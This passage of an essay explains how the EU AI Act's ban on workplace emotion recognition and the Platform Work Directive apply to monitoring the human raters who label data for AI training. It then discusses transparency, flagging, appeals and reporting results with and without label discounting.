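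The article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data, which the Act defines as data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In its guidelines, the European Commission nevertheless interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Facial expressions, voice, posture and typing patterns all count as such data. Under this interpretation, an employer who uses AI to infer anger from the rhythm of a rater's typing breaks the ban, but one who infers it from the typed words does not. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

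The ban covers boredom and anxiety but not fatigue, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain. According to the guidelines, an employer may use AI to measure boredom or anxiety only where stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger, such as when working near dangerous machinery, and even then may not use the data to assess performance.

This distinction is hard to apply for a company that wants to monitor raters, because drooping eyelids may be a sign of either tiredness or boredom. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that signs of fatigue can look like emotions, and that it is unclear whether detecting mood counts as inferring an emotion.

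The guidelines define the workplace to include online work, contractors, the self-employed and job applicants, so a freelancer who rates answers at home has the same protection as an office employee. Customers don't have this protection, so a call centre may analyse its callers' voices for anger, but not its employees'. Someone who uses a voice assistant at work is a customer of one company and a worker at another, so the ban might apply to them.

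The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the ban on workplace emotion recognition, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists among the prohibited practices. The amendment added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual images of people who have not consented, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It also delayed the duties for many high-risk systems, including some in biometrics and employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

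### Stricter rules for labour platforms

The other law is stricter but covers fewer companies. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to digital labour platforms, which organise paid work through websites or apps and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Platforms may not use these systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. They also may not use other data to infer that state, a disability or the worker's health, including chronic disease.

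The article makes no exception for safety or consent, and it isn't restricted to biometric data. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees, but only for work they do inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A rater in Nairobi who works for a French platform gets no protection from it, and neither do many of the lowest-paid raters.

The table applies the two laws to the signals a company might use to detect a rater's state. The directive doesn't define "psychological state", so its effect on measures of tiredness is uncertain.

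| Signal | AI Act's workplace ban | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, breaks and time of day | Outside the ban | Lawful as a record of work, but doubtful as a way to infer a state |
| Repeated pairs and planted errors | Outside the ban | Lawful as a check on the labels |
| Response time, to detect skimming | Outside the ban | Probably lawful |
| Anger in written comments | Outside the ban | Unlawful |
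| Anger in voice, face or typing rhythm | Inside the ban | Unlawful |
| Heart rate or pupil size, to detect fatigue | Outside the ban | Uncertain, and unlawful if it amounts to inferring health or psychological state |
| A rater's own report of being upset | Outside the ban | Unlawful if an automated system processes it |

A platform would be safer basing its rule on the work than on the rater's condition. For example, it could give half weight to labels made after the eighth hour without having to decide whether any rater was exhausted.

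Neither law would stop a company from counting swear words in ordinary users' messages, as Claude Code did, but data protection law still applies to users. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

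EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied in part. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

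Until a country passes its law, a rater there generally can't rely on the directive in a case against a private company. The Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to put a directive on whistleblowers into national law. Once the national laws are in force, a platform that breaks the rules on workers' data could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

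For raters elsewhere, Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify a new treaty on platform work, which would set minimum standards worldwide. The treaty comes from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

### Making a rule legitimate

Raters and users can have good reason to reject a rule even if it is lawful. Publishing the rule at least lets them know what to object to. The European Union's directive already requires platforms to tell workers what data their automated decision-making systems use and how much weight the main factors carry. Platforms must do this before any change that affects working conditions. A platform could argue that the requirement doesn't apply to a weight that affects only a model's training and never a worker's pay or access to tasks, but a developer could still publish that weight.

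Publishing the rules makes some of them easier to cheat. If raters learn that quick answers count for less, they can leave the page open for another minute before clicking. A rule about shift length is harder to evade, at least when the platform records the hours.

Asking raters for consent adds little when they need the work. According to Silva, journalists found in 2024 that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action. Workers who accept that condition are unlikely to refuse one about how their labels are weighted. Negotiating with workers' representatives would be more meaningful than asking each rater, because representatives can compare rules and press for changes. The directive entitles them to an expert's help when a platform plans major changes to its automated systems, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must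 pay for the expert. But raters can't consent for the people who will use the model.

Raters could also flag their own doubtful labels. A rater may know, for example, that they were worrying about a sick child when they read the last pair, which no monitoring system would detect. Few may use the option, just as few buyers use their right to cancel, and raters who lose a fee by setting a pair aside will use it least. Developers should therefore pay for flagged work.

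The wording of the flag matters legally. A button that says "I'm too upset to judge this" creates data about a worker's emotional state, which a platform's automated systems are not allowed to process even if the worker volunteers it. The platform can avoid this with a button that says "ask me again later", which records only what the worker wants done with the label.

Appeals are most useful when a flag affects someone's income. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The directive entitles workers to an explanation of automated decisions. If a decision affects an essential part of their contract, such as payment or access to their account, they can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two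 weeks.

Allowing appeals over single labels would make little sense, because a 20-minute review costs four times as much as a five-minute label at the same hourly wage. An appeal is more worthwhile against a classification, such as "unreliable after 10 p.m.", that affects hundreds of a rater's labels.

A developer can also report results with and without discounting. In the two-region example, it would publish both 47.5% and 51.7%, so readers could see that a rule about working hours had changed which answer won. Breaking the figures down by region would show whose influence had fallen. Counting the labels both ways takes almost no extra work, although training a second reward model takes more.

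Unlike consent or an appeal, comparing the results with and without the discount doesn't depend on raters having the time or confidence to speak up. It also narrows the argument, because the discount matters little on questions where the same answer wins either way. Where the winners differ, the comparison can't show which is right. A developer could put those questions to a panel of raters and users that includes people who work at night, and pay them for enough time to read both answers.
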